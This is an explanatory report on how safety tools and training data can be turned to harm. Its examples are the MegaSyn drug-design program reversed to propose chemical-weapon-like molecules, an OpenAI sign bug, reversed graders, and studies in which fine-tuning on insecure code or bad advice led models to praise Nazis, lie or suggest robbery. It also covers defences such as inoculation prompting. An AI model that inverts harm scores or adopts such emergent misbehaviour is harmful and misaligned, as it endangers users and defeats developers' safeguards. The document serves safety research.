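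A similar system could hold the weapons answers that companies generate to train classifiers. Approved researchers could test whether answers with false details train a classifier as well as accurate ones. Abuse images would need stricter rules, because even approved researchers usually cannot lawfully receive copies. An authorised organisation would have to keep the images and run the researchers' programs on them, as NASK did.

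## A toxicity predictor run in reverse

A developer who never stores a harmful example may still build a model that scores harm. The score is itself a risk, because a program that can search for the least harmful output can also search for the most harmful one. A small drug company showed how easy this is, using software that normally steers its drug designs away from toxicity.

### An exercise for a security conference

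Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses a program called MegaSyn to propose molecules for new drugs. In simplified form, MegaSyn scores a molecule m by

S(m) = A(m) − λT(m),

where A is the molecule's predicted effect on its biological target, T is its predicted toxicity, and λ sets how heavily toxicity counts against it. For a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological weapons in 2021, the company's Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues changed the minus sign to a plus.

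In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that these included known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules that the program predicted would be even more toxic. This surprised the team because the training data had not included those weapons. A harm predictor can therefore lead to the worst cases even if it was trained only on milder ones.

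The team did not make any of the molecules or use the computer to narrow down the list, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the program. Their 2022 paper left out details of the method, which only the reviewers could see. The conference hosts approved the paper before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more details. Ekins has since asked whether they should have published it at all. The team could delete the molecules but would still know how to generate them again.

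Proposing a molecule is still far from making a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* lists obstacles such as unstable compounds, raw materials and manufacturing capacity, and argues that they also help explain why AI alone has not produced miracle drugs.

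The toxicity figures were also only predictions, and a search for the highest ones tends to favour overestimates. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug design methods, notes that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but did not show that the molecules were poisonous.

The gap between design and production may narrow. The OPCW (2026), which implements the ban on chemical weapons, warns that people could misuse AI tools to design toxic chemicals with less expertise and time. It adds that automated laboratories could reduce the need for practical skill, although most are still in advanced research settings.

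### A sign error at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed a score while training a language model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy way. Labellers chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. The researchers told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive.

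A penalty kept the text natural by discouraging the model from moving too far from the original language model. Let ρ(y | x) be the original model's probability of writing continuation y after passage x, r the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Ideally, training produces a model that writes y with a probability proportional to

ρ(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

A change to the code then flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training still favoured natural language. The bug in effect replaced r with −r in the formula. Suppose that β is 1, and that the original model is equally likely to write a cheerful continuation with a reward of 2 and an explicit one with a reward of −2. Correct training would make the cheerful one about 55 times as likely as the explicit one, and the error reverses that ratio.

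The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggest giving labellers something like Toyota's Andon cord, so that any of them could stop a training run that was going wrong.

### Why a harm score works in both directions

If h(x) is the harm score of an output x, then

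argmax h(x) = argmin [−h(x)],

where argmax means the output with the highest score and argmin the output with the lowest. Any method that can minimise h can therefore maximise it once somebody adds a minus sign. A more accurate score is a better safeguard, but also a better guide for an attacker.

A reversed score is dangerous only if the search stays among realistic outputs. When the OpenAI researchers trained a model for positive text without the penalty, it produced repeated words such as "easily easily easily". Searching with a reversed harm score could similarly produce nonsense that wrongly scores as extremely harmful. MegaSyn and OpenAI's language model avoided this because each could already generate plausible candidates.

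An attacker also needs access to the score. Urbina and colleagues proposed checking users' credentials and offering such models through an interface that limits what each user can generate, similar to the access rules for hazardous datasets. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such controls could be premature without evidence that the software makes weapons easier to develop. A safety classifier that returns only "blocked" or "allowed" is less useful to an attacker than one that returns a number, because the attacker cannot tell which of two blocked texts scored higher.

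### Reversing a written rule

A written rule is even easier to reverse than a trained score, since anyone can change "reward accurate answers" to "reward inaccurate answers". In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI wrote instructions for two graders, one rewarding correct answers and the other incorrect ones, and used them to train the reasoning model o3-mini. The tasks covered programming and advice on health, law and car maintenance.

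In several of these areas, models trained with the reversed grader gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. The effect was stronger in a helpful-only version of o3-mini. Nobody had to supply harmful answers, because the model wrote its own and the grader rewarded the worst. Leaving harmful examples out of training therefore does not remove the risk that a reversed grader will teach a model harmful behavior.

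Reversing a ban on nerve agent recipes produces only a request for one, because the chemical knowledge is in the model that applies the rule, not in the rule. A trained toxicity predictor, by contrast, contains some of the chemistry itself. A developer can therefore publish a general rule with little risk, but should be more careful with a capable grader.

More specific rules are also more hazardous. For instance, an attacker could use Sharma and colleagues' detailed grading lists for weapons answers as a target without reversing anything.

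### Harmful examples as a training target

Harmful training data can likewise be used to prevent harm or to cause it. Training a classifier on a harmful answer x makes it better at recognising that answer, but training a language model on the same text reduces −log p(x), which makes the model more likely to write it. People have also used published collections of harmful requests to remove refusals from open models.

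Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can produce many other kinds, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). This effect is more direct than that of the pretraining documents that only describe misbehaving AI.

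Wang and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-4o after training it on bad advice in any of eight fields, including education and personal finance. One version, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Training on matching sets of correct advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, so there is reason to be cautious about training on weapons recipes with plausible false details.

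The rates depend heavily on the model, the data and the questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports one of the highest, for the small open model OLMo 3 7B. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chat, then asked their questions both in ordinary conversation and with instructions to fill in a template and answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the training data. The figures for Llama and Gemma are earlier results cited in *Position* (2026), a critique of this research.

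| Model | Fine-tuning data | Questions | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Wrong advice on cars, careers or education | Ordinary | Over 40% |
| Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 | Dangerous sports advice | Ordinary | Under 10% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Ordinary | Under 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Coding format | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Ordinary | Under 2.1% |
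| GPT-4.1 | 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Coding format | 43.3% |

The studies used different questions and definitions of misalignment, so the table cannot be used to rank the models. The subject of the advice seems to matter less. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the misalignment rates were 26.8% after bad medical advice, 27.3% after sports advice and 34.5% after financial advice.

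Some models hardly show the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and it was generally worse in larger models. The OLMo result shows that size is not the only factor. Stopping training earlier usually prevented the effect while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models across 13 datasets. The two newest were the least affected, but newer models were not consistently more resistant.

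### Does the data have to be harmful?

The experiments in *Position* suggest that harmful training content is not the only cause of misaligned answers. Models fine-tuned on unusual but harmless tastes in art gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and those fine-tuned on a preference for toilet humour and similar material did so 4.5% of the time. An earlier study found a rate of 4.0% after training on insecure code. These rates are all low and come from different experiments.

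In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation than the common one, which is that the model has adopted an evil character. They tested 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and used the original model's activations to measure how close each prompt was to the fine-tuning data. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

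Changing the data's format from advice to code, or from code to advice, also changed the misalignment rate greatly, even though the content stayed the same. The advice versions did more harm. This suggests that a harmful dataset is most dangerous to a model whose users ask similar questions in a similar form. However, another language model assigned the harm scores, and their correlation with human ratings was only 0.60.

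### Stating the reason for the data

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. These models showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. The researchers suggested that the request gave an innocent explanation for the code, so training on it didn't teach the models to be malicious.

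Tan, Woodruff and colleagues turned this into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). During training, they add an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove that instruction when people use the model. In a simple test, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers in Spanish, all in capital letters, and added "You always speak in Spanish" to each example. The model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

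The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including one of insecure code, though the models still learned to write such code. A similar instruction that mentioned programming but not errors did not help, so the method seems to depend on describing the unwanted behaviour.

Tan and colleagues think it works by making the training examples less surprising. Suppose a model normally gives a certain insecure answer with probability 0.01, but with probability 0.5 when told to write bad code. The loss, −log p, is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.7 with it. With the lower loss, training corrects the model less, so it is less likely to change how the model behaves everywhere else.

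The protection is incomplete. When Dubiński and colleagues presented ordinary questions as material for a class, GPT-4.1 trained on the educational requests gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 trained with the "evil assistant" instruction also misbehaved under harmless instructions, including one to be truth-seeking.

Training on good examples afterwards has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. But when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when a question used the coding format. A developer who tested only ordinary questions could easily miss this.
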